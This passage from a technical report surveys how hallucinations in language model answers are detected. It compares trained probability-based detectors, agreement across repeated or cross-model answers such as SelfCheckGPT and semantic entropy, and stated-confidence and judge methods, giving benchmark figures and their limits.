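2. Each piece has a fixed list of 3,072 random numbers as its identifier, and GURI averages the identifiers of a candidate's pieces.
3. A small network combines each identifier with the candidate's probability into a single value.
4. A network with LOS-Net's design reads these values across the answer and produces the score.

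Across three open models and three question sets, GURI had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.72 for LOS-Net. On GPT-4.1, the averages were 0.72 for GURI and 0.67 for LOS-Net, though GURI did not improve on LOS-Net on TriviaQA, one of the three question sets. The GPT-4.1 result is the better guide to gray-box use because the open-model data was prepared using the full vocabulary.

Random identifiers worked better than ones that encode meaning in all nine combinations of model and question set. This complicates the example of "big" and "huge", because random identifiers contain no information about which words are similar. The network can learn that two words are similar only from the labelled answers. Some of the gain may come from simpler associations between particular tokens and wrong answers.

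The labels make such shortcuts possible. Goldshtein and colleagues marked an answer true if it contained the reference answer as a string, and false otherwise. A refusal without that string counted as false, and refusals tend to use recognizable words. The open models also had to generate 100 tokens even if they finished answering sooner, and a match in the surplus text was enough for an answer to be marked true.

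### New models and new subjects

A trained detector is most useful if it works on answers unlike those it learned from. The table shows how detectors performed on such answers without retraining. The figures for LOS-Net and GURI come from Goldshtein and colleagues, and those for HALT come from Shapiro and colleagues. "Simple score" means the best of several summaries of the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote.

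| Detector | New model, same kind of question | New kind of question, same model |
|---|---|---|
| LOS-Net | beat the simple score in 7 of 18 tests | AUROC 0.70 between two sets of general-knowledge questions (simple score 0.62); 0.53 when a source text was added or removed (simple score 0.59) |
| GURI | beat the simple score in 17 of 18 tests | AUROC 0.73 and 0.53 in the same two situations |
| HALT | macro-F1 fell from 0.67 to 0.54 | beat perplexity on all six kinds of task absent from training, with macro-F1 from 0.48 to 0.77 |

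LOS-Net and GURI both dropped to near guessing when they were trained on questions without a source text and tested on questions with one, or the reverse. An operator who trains a detector on a chatbot's answers from memory and later connects the chatbot to a document search could therefore get a monitor that performs worse than a simple average. HALT's training data included answers based on documents, which may have helped it across tasks, but it too lost most of its advantage when the probabilities came from another model.

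Some labelled answers from the new setting can fix much of this. Bar-Shalom and colleagues took versions of LOS-Net trained on one model or subject and trained them further on another. The retrained versions beat the best simple score in 15 of 18 tests across models and 15 of 18 across subjects. Labels can sometimes be reused. Shapiro and colleagues trained a separate detector for each of eight models by running the same labelled texts through every model, and reported that the computing took minutes per model. This works only if the model returns probabilities for text the operator supplies. If a service returns them only for its own model's answers, someone has to label a new set of those answers.

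## What does it show when a model answers the same question several times?

When a model answers the same question several times, known facts tend to recur and invented details tend to change, as the three birthdays did. In a medical example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong, although the instructions were identical.

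To measure disagreement between answers, a monitor has to ignore differences in phrasing. Monitors usually do this with a small natural language inference (NLI) model, which estimates whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The main methods differ in how they use these estimates.

### Checking an answer sentence by sentence

SelfCheckGPT, from 2023, gives each sentence of an answer its own risk score:

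1. The model writes the answer that the user will see.
2. It answers the same prompt N more times at a temperature of 1.
3. An NLI program estimates, for each sentence and each extra answer, the probability that the two contradict each other.
4. The sentence's score is the average of these probabilities:

S(sentence) = (1/N) × Σₙ P(contradiction between the sentence and sample n)

The calculation uses the NLI program's raw scores for "implies" and "contradicts" and ignores its score for "neither", so an extra answer that never mentions the detail still raises or lowers the score. In a second version, a language model checks whether each extra answer supports the sentence. A "yes" counts as 0, a "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the score is the average. A sentence that gets 5 "yes" and 15 "no" results from 20 extra answers scores 0.75.

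Manakul and colleagues tested the method on GPT-3, then one of the strongest models available. GPT-3 wrote 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, containing 1,908 sentences in total. Human annotators judged 40% of the sentences entirely invented, 33% partly false and 27% accurate. The monitor drew 20 extra answers for each passage.

The researchers reported the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages the share of correct flags across all thresholds. Random scoring gives an area equal to the base rate. The table's last column counts only entirely invented sentences and excludes passages that were invented throughout.

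| Score | All false sentences | Invented sentences in other passages |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 73.0 | 29.7 |
| Average of −ln p over the sentence | 83.2 | 38.9 |
| Highest −ln p in the sentence | 87.5 | 35.9 |
| SelfCheckGPT with NLI | 92.5 | 45.2 |
| SelfCheckGPT with a language model | 93.4 | 53.2 |

The often-quoted scores above 92 come from a setting in which flagging every sentence would have been right 73% of the time. Scores are much lower in the last column, which is closer to how a better model behaves, with errors scattered through mostly accurate text.

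In another experiment, Manakul and colleagues replaced the 20 extra answers with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article. The language-model version's score barely changed in the test on all false sentences, from 93.4 to 93.6, but rose from 53.2 to 65.3 in the harder test. So repeated answers were almost as useful as a reference text for recognizing text that was entirely made up, but clearly worse for finding isolated errors.

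### Grouping answers by meaning

Semantic entropy gives one score for the whole question, unlike SelfCheckGPT, which scores each sentence. The monitor samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning, and computes the entropy of the groups. Two answers belong to the same group only if each implies the other in the context of the question. The context matters because "Paris" is not a statement on its own, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?", it and "France's capital is Paris" imply each other.

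In the version that uses token probabilities, the probability of a group is the sum of the probabilities of its answers:

p(group) = Σ p(answer | question), over all answers in the group

SE = −Σ p(group) × ln p(group), over all groups

Kuhn and colleagues illustrate this with three answers that have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If the answers are "Paris", "Rome" and "London", they form three groups and the semantic entropy is 0.94. If they are "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London", the first two form one group with a probability of 0.9, and the semantic entropy is 0.33. Ordinary entropy, which treats every wording as different, is 0.94 in both cases.

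The text-only version, called discrete semantic entropy, replaces these probabilities with counts:

p(group) = number of answers in the group / number of answers drawn

Farquhar and colleagues introduced the version based on counts because GPT-4 did not return probabilities at the time, and found that it worked about as well as the version based on probabilities. Counts vary by chance, so an answer with a probability of 0.1 may appear in none of ten samples or in three. The version based on probabilities gives that answer the right weight once it has appeared. However, counts have an advantage with models that reason before answering, because they show when attempts reach different answers, and the log-probabilities of the final answer do not.

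In their 2023 experiments, Kuhn and colleagues used open models from the OPT family with up to 30 billion parameters. They also checked the grouping step against 300 hand-labelled cases. It was right in 92.7% of cases from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, and 95.5% of cases from CoQA, a set of questions about passages.

The best-known result comes from the 2024 *Nature* paper by Farquhar and colleagues. They drew ten answers per question in 30 combinations of task and model, with open models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignores meaning and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the models' internal states. Its AUROC stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. The average is a poor guide to newer models and other tasks, because these models are now old and answered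 in single sentences without a source text.

Longer answers must first be split into claims. If a model writes a biography twice, one version may start with the person's family and the other with their career, and this difference doesn't indicate an error. Farquhar and colleagues had a program extract 150 factual claims from 21 biographies by GPT-4 and write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered every question three times. The monitor computed the entropy of these answers together with the original claim, and averaged it over the questions for that claim. This method scores each claim, much as SelfCheckGPT scores each sentence, but takes many more model calls.

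### A worked example with ten answers

Suppose a monitor asks ten times when a writer died. Five answers give 1987, three give 1989 and two give 1978. The groups have shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the text-only semantic entropy is

−(0.5 × ln 0.5 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) = 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03

The unit is the nat, which is used with the natural logarithm. The table compares this grouping with other ways ten answers can fall into groups. Its last column shows a simpler score, the chance that two random draws from the ten answers disagree, where both draws can pick the same answer.

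| Sizes of the groups | Semantic entropy (nats) | Average disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 9, 1 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| 5, 5 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 5, 3, 2 | 1.03 | 0.62 |
| ten groups of 1 | 2.30 | 0.90 |

The entropy of ten answers is at most ln 10, or 2.30. *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2025) uses this limit to turn the entropy into a confidence between 0 and 1. For the groups of 5, 3 and 2, the confidence is 1 − 1.03/2.30 = 0.55. Because this is a rescaled entropy, there is no reason to expect 55% of such answers to be right.

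All ten answers in the example get the same risk score of 1.03, whichever one the user sees. A SelfCheckGPT-style score instead compares the displayed answer with the other nine. An answer of 1987 contradicts five of the nine and scores 0.56, while 1989 scores 0.78 and 1978 scores 0.89. The most common answer therefore gets the lowest risk score, which helps only if that answer is usually right. If the writer died in 1978, the correct answer gets the highest risk score and the most common wrong answer gets the lowest.

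Ten identical answers have an entropy of 0 whether they are right or wrong, so a stable error looks exactly like a well-known fact.

### Number of samples, temperature and grouping

The score also depends on three choices by the operator that have nothing to do with the model's knowledge.

With few samples, a monitor can easily miss a less likely answer. If the model gives a second answer 10% of the time, three samples miss it in 73% of cases, ten in 35% and twenty in 12%. The maximum entropy also rises with the number of samples, from 1.10 for three answers to 2.30 for ten, so a threshold chosen for ten answers doesn't carry over to five.

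The benefit of more answers levels off early. When Manakul and colleagues reduced the extra answers from 20 to 4, the correlation between SelfCheckGPT's scores for whole passages and human ratings fell only from 0.78 to 0.76. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested six sample sizes between 3 and 20 answers. Ten answers gave the highest average AUROC across six sets of text questions, though the best number varied by set.

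Temperature changes how often the less likely answers appear. In the earlier example, two candidates have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1. The chance that ten one-token answers are all the same is about 35% at that temperature, roughly 90% at 0.5 and 6% at 2. Higher temperatures expose more alternatives, but they also cause random errors on questions the model usually gets right.

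Pawar and colleagues tested a trained classifier that combines agreement with token probabilities, and found no temperature that suited every task. On HotpotQA, the classifier's AUROC rose from 0.63 at a temperature of 0.5 to 0.71 at 1.2. On AmbigQA, a set of questions with more than one valid answer, it fell from 0.70 to 0.46.

The grouping step can be too strict or too loose. Farquhar and colleagues describe a case where it was too strict. When a model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others just 1998. The full date implies the year, but not the reverse, so the program put them in separate groups. The question therefore received a high risk score, even though the answers agreed for most purposes.

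Experiments by Pawar and colleagues suggest the opposite fault. The researchers converted each answer into a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its meaning, and grouped answers whose lists were similar enough, instead of testing for mutual implication. Two summaries of a financial report that differ in a single figure can easily end up in the same group, although they contradict each other. On the financial summaries, 99% of cases labelled as hallucinations had all their answers in one group, which makes the semantic entropy 0.

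Some of these cases may be stable errors, but for at least one model, grouping the answers seems to have discarded useful information. With GPT-5.4, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.49 on the summaries, while a score that used the same similarities without grouping the answers reached 0.75. With GPT-4.1-mini, neither score was better than guessing.

### Asking again under a different prompt

A monitor can change the prompt and ask once more instead of repeating the same prompt many times. In *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression*, Joo, Min and colleagues (2025) first let the model answer normally, then asked the same question with the reply already begun as "I am not sure but it could be". An NLI program compared the two answers, and the risk score was its contradiction score minus its implication score.

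The paper dates from September 2025 but tested only GPT-3, the same version used in the original SelfCheckGPT experiment. Its results come from a hand-checked sample of about 1,000 questions from each of two collections. On HotpotQA, 88% of the true answers stayed the same under the hedged prompt, compared with 45% of the false ones. On NQ-open, which consists of real Google searches, the figures were 90% and 43%. A monitor that flagged every changed answer on HotpotQA would therefore catch 55% of the false answers and wrongly flag 12% of the true ones.

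On the full question sets, the method's AUROC was 0.727 on HotpotQA and 0.741 on NQ-open. SelfCheckGPT, with eight extra answers at a temperature of 0.5, scored 0.730 and 0.681. For GPT-3, one well-chosen extra call worked about as well as eight ordinary ones on HotpotQA and better on NQ-open.

The benefit seems to come from disturbing the prompt rather than from the hedge itself. When the prefilled words were "It must be", which express confidence, the AUROC was still 0.746 on HotpotQA and 0.723 on NQ-open. The comparison step can also fail. When asked what lies 25 miles south of Groom Lake, GPT-3 first answered Rachel, Nevada, and then Las Vegas under the hedged prompt, but the NLI program scored the two answers as agreeing.

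### How much information repeated answers contain

Researchers have proposed many formulas for measuring disagreement. In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) estimated the most that a better formula could still improve results. For each question, they drew ten answers and had an NLI program score how strongly each answer implies every other, from 0 to 1, producing a ten-by-ten table. Semantic entropy, average disagreement and several more elaborate scores can all be computed from this table alone.

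The researchers then trained a neural network on such tables, using labelled answers, to predict whether the model's answer was true or false. The network could learn any pattern in the table that predicts errors, so its AUROC approximates the best that any formula could achieve. They did this for three open models on both TriviaQA and SQuAD. In every case, the best existing formula scored close to the network, and average disagreement was among the strongest formulas. The best formula varied from case to case, so an operator needs labelled answers to choose one, but would gain little by inventing another.

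This ceiling applies to the information in the table. If the NLI program fails to detect a changed digit, the table doesn't record the change, so a better comparison program could raise the ceiling. Different prompts could also raise it, because they produce different answers.

Bera, Ali and colleagues (2026) report what appears to be a far larger gain in *BEACON*. They asked Mistral 7B each question in several ways, including rewording it and requesting step-by-step reasoning, with almost 30 calls per question. A trained classifier combined 31 signals from the replies, some based on token probabilities. Its AUROC was 0.81 on seven question sets combined, compared with 0.60 for semantic entropy.

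When Bera and colleagues trained and tested the classifier within one question set at a time, its AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.75. The share of false answers varied from 27% in one set to 85% in another, so a classifier in the combined test can raise its AUROC by recognizing which set a question comes from, even if it can't tell true answers from false ones within that set. Training on fewer examples may also explain part of the drop from the combined test. The range within single sets is the better estimate of performance for an operator whose chatbot answers one kind of question.

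### Bringing in a second model

Xue and colleagues did find a way past the ceiling, which was to put the same question to a second model. It also gives ten answers, and the monitor measures how often they disagree with those of the first. The combined score is a weighted average:

risk = (1 − λ) × disagreement within the first model + λ × disagreement between the models

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1 and has to be tuned on labelled answers. If the first model answers 1987 ten times and the second answers 1989 ten times, the disagreement within the first model is 0 and the disagreement between the two is 1, so with λ at 0.5 the risk is 0.5. Sampling only the first model, however many times, could not have produced this warning.

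Adding Llama 3 70B as the second model raised AUROC by an average of about 0.10 on SQuAD and TriviaQA, and 0.07 on Natural Questions (the collection from which NQ-open is drawn), compared with using repeated answers alone. A second model weaker than the first could also improve detection, provided it was not given too much weight.

A large second model can require far more computation than the first, so Xue and colleagues also tested a two-stage scheme. The monitor passes an answer if the first model's repeated answers mostly agree, flags it if they disagree a lot, and runs the second model only on the cases in between. The savings were moderate. Keeping 95% of the gain from using the second model on every question meant running it on 72% to 87% of them, depending on the question set. Keeping 70% of the gain meant running it on 40% to 49%.

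Under this scheme, the second model never checks a false answer that the first model repeats ten times. A second model helps most with these errors, so an operator who is mainly worried about them should use it to check the answers that the first model repeats most consistently.

A second model helps only if it does not make the same mistake as the first. If a writer died in 1978 and both models give the year of death as 1987 every time, every disagreement score is 0. There is good evidence that models often make the same mistakes. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) examined the wrong options that models choose in multiple-choice tests and found that these choices are systematically correlated between models.

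*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same option when both are wrong. On a question with four options, two models that err independently and at random would agree a third of the time. The paper reports that models' errors are correlated, and substantially more so when the models are individually accurate, come from the same developer, or share a base architecture. One possible reason is that some wrong options are closer to the truth, and the better models tend to choose those.

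The gain that Xue and colleagues measured still holds, because their tests already included any errors the models shared, but it may be smaller with current models. Their five models date from 2023 and 2024, and if more accurate models tend to make the same errors as each other, a second model's answer may now be less useful. Multiple-choice tests may overstate how often models share errors in free-text answers, where there are many more ways to be wrong. An operator can reduce shared errors by choosing a second model from another developer, and should measure the gain on its own questions before paying for the extra calls.

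### Combining agreement with token probabilities

When a service returns log-probabilities with each repeated answer, a hybrid score can combine them with a measure of how much the answers agree. This is done in the hope that one will show uncertainty when the other doesn't, for example when all the answers agree but some of their token probabilities are low.

Pawar and colleagues studied four such combinations. Two need no labelled answers for training, although an operator still needs some to set the threshold:

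- **TopK** adds two numbers. One is the entropy among the top candidates at each token, averaged over each answer and then over all answers. The other is the variance of the answers' mean log-probabilities, which is high if the model was much more certain of its wording in some attempts than in others.
- **CoCoA**, an earlier method, multiplies the uncertainty of the displayed answer's tokens by the answer's average dissimilarity to the other samples. Because it multiplies, a value near 0 for either factor makes the whole score low.

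The other two need answers already marked true or false:

- **Gated** uses an entropy-based score if the answers form two or more groups. If they form only one, it uses a classifier trained on the token probabilities.
- **Stacked** gives the agreement scores and the token probabilities to a single classifier for every question.

One weakness in Gated's design is that it ranks entropies and the classifier's probabilities on the same scale, although only entropies can exceed 1. A question whose answers fall into groups of 5, 3 and 2 would always count as riskier than one whose answers form a single group, even if the classifier were almost certain that the single answer was false.

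The researchers tested these methods on seven sets of 30 to 200 questions each. The table shows the AUROC for GPT-4.1-mini. It uses the length-adjusted version of CoCoA and the main versions of Gated and Stacked.

| Task | Semantic entropy | TopK | CoCoA | Gated | Stacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law facts | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Ambiguous questions (AmbigQA) | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
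| Summaries of financial texts | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Questions combining several facts (HotpotQA) | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Questions about a passage (SQuAD) | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Questions about long documents | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Amounts on handwritten cheques | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.76 |

Semantic entropy performed close to chance on six of the seven tasks, far below the 0.79 reported in 2024. The models, tasks and grouping method had all changed since then, so the comparison doesn't show which change caused the drop. Part of the reason is that all the samples often formed one group even in cases labelled as hallucinations. The share of those cases ranged from 39% on AmbigQA to 99% on financial summaries.

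Token probabilities revealed some of these cases. Among questions with a single group, the median TopK score was higher for false answers than for true ones on six of the seven tasks. However, the scores for true and false answers overlapped heavily. Depending on the task, 21% to 56% of the false answers in single groups scored lower than the median true answer. The model had repeated these false answers and also given their words high probabilities.

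Across 26 combinations of task and model, Stacked was best or tied for best in 11, CoCoA in seven, TopK in five, Gated in three and a purely agreement-based score in one. Stacked was also the most dependable, with an AUROC within 0.05 of the best method's in 20 of the 26. The exact ranking is uncertain because the samples were small, and on every task the leading method's confidence interval overlapped with at least one other method's.

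Some of Stacked's success may not carry over to other settings. On SQuAD, the most informative feature was answer length. The right answers there are short phrases from the passage, so a long answer is suspicious for reasons specific to that test. Pawar and colleagues also tested each classifier only on the kind of question it was trained on.

The number of candidates the service returns also affects TopK's performance. On the finance and law questions, raising it from one to three increased TopK's AUROC for GPT-4.1-mini from 0.62 to 0.72. GPT-5.4 returned only one candidate in these tests, so the entropy part of TopK was 0 and the score depended only on the variance between answers.

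Bouchard and Chauhan take a simpler approach in UQLM, a free software toolkit. It converts each score to a confidence between 0 and 1 and takes a weighted average:

confidence = w₁ × s₁ + w₂ × s₂ + … + wₖ × sₖ

The weights on the scores add up to 1, and the operator tunes them on graded answers. The scores can include agreement between repeated answers, token probabilities and a language model's assessment of whether the answer is correct. The 2025 tests used GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which were already old. They covered 1,000 questions from each of six benchmarks, with 15 extra answers per question.

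Even a single agreement score was useful as a filter. Gemini answered only 28% of the NQ-open questions correctly, but 63% of its answers were correct when the best agreement score gave them a confidence above 0.6.

The weighted average added little to the best single score. By AUROC, it came first or second on four of the six benchmarks for Gemini. By F1, calculated for correct answers, it beat the best single score only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 0.62 to 0.58. It tied on two benchmarks and was slightly worse on three. But the best single score differed between benchmarks, and Bouchard and Chauhan identified it from the test results. An operator wouldn't have those results in advance and would need graded answers to pick one score or tune the weights.

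## Can a model be asked whether an answer is true?

A monitor can also ask a language model directly whether an answer is true. There are three common ways to do this.

A monitor can use three methods to ask a model whether an answer is true. The simplest is verbalized confidence, in which the model states how sure it is of its own answer. The second is P(True), from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly et al., 2022). The model proposes an answer, then receives a new prompt asking whether that answer is true, and the monitor reads the probability the model assigns to the word "True". In the third, a second model judges the first model's answer, often with a source document to check it against.

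| Procedure | What the prompt asks for | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | An answer, and a number c from 0 to 100 for how likely it is to be right | 1 − c/100 |
| P(True) | One word, "True" or "False", about a proposed answer | 1 − p("True") / (p("True") + p("False")) |
| Model judge | A verdict on another model's answer, and a confidence c in that verdict | 1 − c/100 if the verdict is "True", c/100 if it is "False" |

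Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.72 to "True", 0.08 to "False" and 0.20 to all other words. P(True) is then 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.08) = 0.90, and the risk is 0.10. This calculation needs log-probabilities, whereas the other two procedures need only text. Kadavath and colleagues found that P(True) works better when the model is shown several of its own sampled answers before it evaluates one of them.

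*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) uses the name "P(True)" differently, for a number that the model writes in a separate call. This report calls that number verbalized confidence.

### Confidence about things that do not exist

The worst result for verbalized confidence comes from Mason and Anand, who tested four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They asked the models "How confident are you in this answer?" and compared the replies with the facts. The AUROC was between 0.28 and 0.36, so false answers usually came with higher confidence than true ones. The questions were of five types:

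- common facts, such as the capital of France
- true but implausible facts, such as the cube-shaped droppings of wombats
- plausible inventions, such as a syndrome with a made-up name or a conference talk that never took place
- obvious inventions, such as treaties that never existed
- private or future matters, such as what is in the next room.

Confidence was moderate on known facts, lower on private and future matters, and highest on the plausible inventions. Mason and Anand attribute this pattern to training that rewards fluent text. An invention can be as fluent as a fact, while recalling an obscure detail may make a model less certain. The experiment did not test this explanation.

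The AUROC depends heavily on how many questions concern invented subjects. A model might state 70% confidence for every right answer, 50% for every ordinary mistake and 90% for everything it says about an invented syndrome. Its AUROC would be 0.20 if invented syndromes accounted for 80% of its false answers and 0.95 if they accounted for 5%, even though the model behaves the same way in both cases. Users sometimes ask about things that don't exist, for example when they misremember the title of a paper, but an operator needs to know how often this happens before applying the inverted result to its own service.

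Other evidence suggests that small models' scores are flat rather than inverted. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. So many tied scores would put the AUROC near 0.5. The results may differ because of the questions or the wording of the prompt.

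The output of Mason and Anand's models did contain better signals. On 200 questions, half of them unanswerable, token entropy had an AUROC of 0.757 across the four models. Even the length of the answer reached 0.63, because invented answers tended to be wordier. (The paper also proves theorems about text-only monitoring, but these do not depend on the inversion.)

### Recent models on factual questions

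Larger and newer models do much better on ordinary trivia. Meyer and colleagues asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 99 TriviaQA questions and compared three scores computed from text alone. The table shows the AUROC of each.

| Score | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated with the answer | 0.956 | 0.937 |
| Confidence stated in a separate call | 0.920 | 0.959 |
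| Agreement with three further answers | 0.765 | 0.790 |

DeepSeek gave nine wrong answers, four of which were stable errors that it repeated in all three further attempts. The AUROC of 0.956 implies that DeepSeek stated lower confidence for these four, on average, than for most of its right answers. In this test, asking the model for its confidence therefore found errors that repeating the question would have missed.

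However, Sonnet made only eight errors in this test, so moving one of them from the top of the risk ranking to the bottom would lower the AUROC by 0.125. The scores also depend on the wording of the prompt. When Meyer and colleagues kept the answers fixed and reworded the request for confidence, the scores for 4% to 9% of the answers crossed a threshold of 0.8.

The gap was narrower in longer texts. DeepSeek wrote 100 claims about 20 people and gave each a confidence score. The average confidence was 0.92 for the 83 claims that Wikipedia supported and 0.83 for the five that it contradicted. If false claims average 0.83, a threshold of 0.8 would pass many of them, even though they tend to rank below the true ones.

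This difference between order and level helps reconcile Meyer's results with less favourable ones. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reports that models from several families consistently state high confidence in wrong answers to questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA (another set of short factual questions). When a model declines to answer, its stated confidence is almost always near zero. A test that counts such replies as errors would therefore make stated confidence look good at finding false answers, even though the model had already said that it did not know.

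ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, measured level and order together with the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome:

Brier = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the confidence as a fraction, and yᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better. A model that guesses among four options and always states 25% confidence would score 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875 on average. The benchmark has 200 multiple-choice questions on spatial reasoning, mathematics, the exact wording of well-known texts, and facts that could not be available to a model, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

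Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best scores of the 15 models, at 0.103. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last with 0.367. It was one of the newest Google models in the test, so newer models do not always give useful confidence.

On the unknowable questions, the models tended to state 25% confidence, the opposite of what Mason and Anand saw with invented syndromes. But low confidence was easier to express here, because the kiosk, unlike the syndromes, exists, and the four answer options suggest 25% for a guess.

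Average confidence also changes too little with difficulty. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. Their stated confidence averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. One task was to guess a person's age at death from sex and current age. The models' average confidence that the guess would be within a year was 34%, but the true probability, based on official life tables, was under 10%. A confidence threshold chosen on easy questions is therefore likely to let through too many errors on hard ones.

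The same stated confidence can also correspond to different accuracy in different models. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave several models 102 questions about charts and tables. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both stated an average confidence of about 98%, but GPT was right 97% of the time and Gemini 84%. Claude Fable 5 was also right 97% of the time, but its average stated confidence was 89%. A confidence threshold of 90% would therefore treat GPT and Claude differently, even though they were equally accurate.

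Asking a model to evaluate its own answer after writing it does not reliably fix calibration. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that, on five sets of factual questions, self-evaluation reduced the share of wrong answers that had high confidence from 88.5% to 39.7%, but reduced calibration error only from 0.357 to 0.340. This can happen if confidence also falls on correct answers. Mathematically rescaling the original confidences roughly halved the calibration error, but more than half of the wrong answers still had high confidence.

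### Verdict probabilities at the ends of the scale

P(True) gives a finer score than a one-word verdict, but most of its values can lie very close to 0 or 1. Gulati and Wunder measured this with their yes-or-no score, which has the same form as P(True). When Gemma 3 12B judged its own solutions to 1,319 school math problems, 1,270 of the scores were at most 0.02 or at least 0.98. Moving the threshold between 0.02 and 0.98 would therefore change at most 49 verdicts. Across three models and two sets of problems, 68% to 96% of the scores fell in these two ranges near 0 and 1.

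The ranking survived this crowding. The AUROC was between 0.70 and 0.87, because scores such as 0.999 and 0.9999 still differ. Many answers had exactly the same score as others, but these groups were small. The largest among Gemma's 1,319 answers contained 64. An operator can spread the scores out by converting each one to log-odds:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

This turns 0.98 into 3.9, 0.999 into 6.9 and 0.9999 into 9.2. The conversion makes it easier to set a threshold, but the order of the scores stays the same, so flagging the same number of answers catches no more errors. The operator still needs checked answers to choose the threshold.

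Another option is to flag a fixed share of answers instead of setting a threshold. A reviewer who checked the 5% of Gemma's solutions with the lowest probability of "yes" would catch 21 of the model's 80 errors. This works for a batch of answers, but a chatbot monitor has to flag or pass each answer as it arrives, so it needs a threshold.

If a monitor reads only the model's verdict word and ignores its probability, every answer falls into one of two groups and most of the ranking is lost. On these problems, AUROC falls from 0.85 to 0.70 for Gemma and from 0.87 to 0.58 for Qwen2.5 7B. Many of the newest closed models do not return log-probabilities, so asking for a number is the main way to get a graded score from them. All these figures come from mathematics, and verdicts on factual questions may be less tightly clustered.

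### A judge with a source document

A judge with a source document can compare two texts instead of relying on memory. In *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Yu-Chung Hsiao tested how the prompt affects such judgments. The basic prompt contains a source and a claim, and asks whether the source states or clearly implies everything in the claim. The judge answers "True" or "False" and adds a confidence from 0 to 100. On the prompt's scale, 95 or more means the verdict is obvious, 45 to 54 means the evidence is mixed, and below 25 means the judge should consider changing its verdict.

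Hsiao added two parts to this prompt:

- **A warning.** It tells the judge, "You have been consistently overconfident in past evaluations," and asks it to look for reasons why it might be wrong, especially before it answers "False".
- **A two-sided argument.** The judge first argues for "True" and then for "False", quoting the source each time, and only then decides. All of this happens in one call.

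The main test covered ten proprietary models and 2,700 claims from nine collections. The full prompt reduced calibration error on all ten models. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the error fell from 8.9% to 3.8% according to the paper's calibration plot, and from 9.1% to 3.3% according to its results table. The gains were smaller on some newer models, such as GPT-5.4 (12.7% to 9.1%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (13.1% to 11.2%).

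Most of the improvement in calibration came from the warning. Alone, it lowered calibration error by an average of 4.5 percentage points on the five older models and 3.6 on the five newer ones. The two-sided argument alone changed calibration error by at most 0.2 points, although it did make the judges use more of the scale. An operator who wants better calibrated numbers can therefore start by adding a few sentences of warning, which takes much less compute than generating two arguments.

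The full prompt did not make the judges much better at telling supported claims from unsupported ones. Hsiao measured this by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims accepted and the share of unsupported claims rejected. All ten models scored between 78% and 83% with the full prompt. Compared with the basic prompt, the older models lost 1.8 points on average and the newer ones gained 0.7.

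Hsiao's results are compatible with Mason and Anand's because the two studies set different tasks. Hsiao's judges evaluated texts written by others, and on two of the three benchmarks they had a source containing the evidence. Mason and Anand's models rated their own recall, in some cases of things that do not exist. The models also differed, with one study using large proprietary models and the other small open ones. Sonnet 5's good results on trivia suggest that access to a source is not the whole explanation.

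A judge that has the source text can still accept false answers. Michael and colleagues also gave their models short passages with questions and ready-made answers. Of these answers, 52% were true and the rest were deliberately false. On average, the models' stated confidence that an answer was right was well above 52%.

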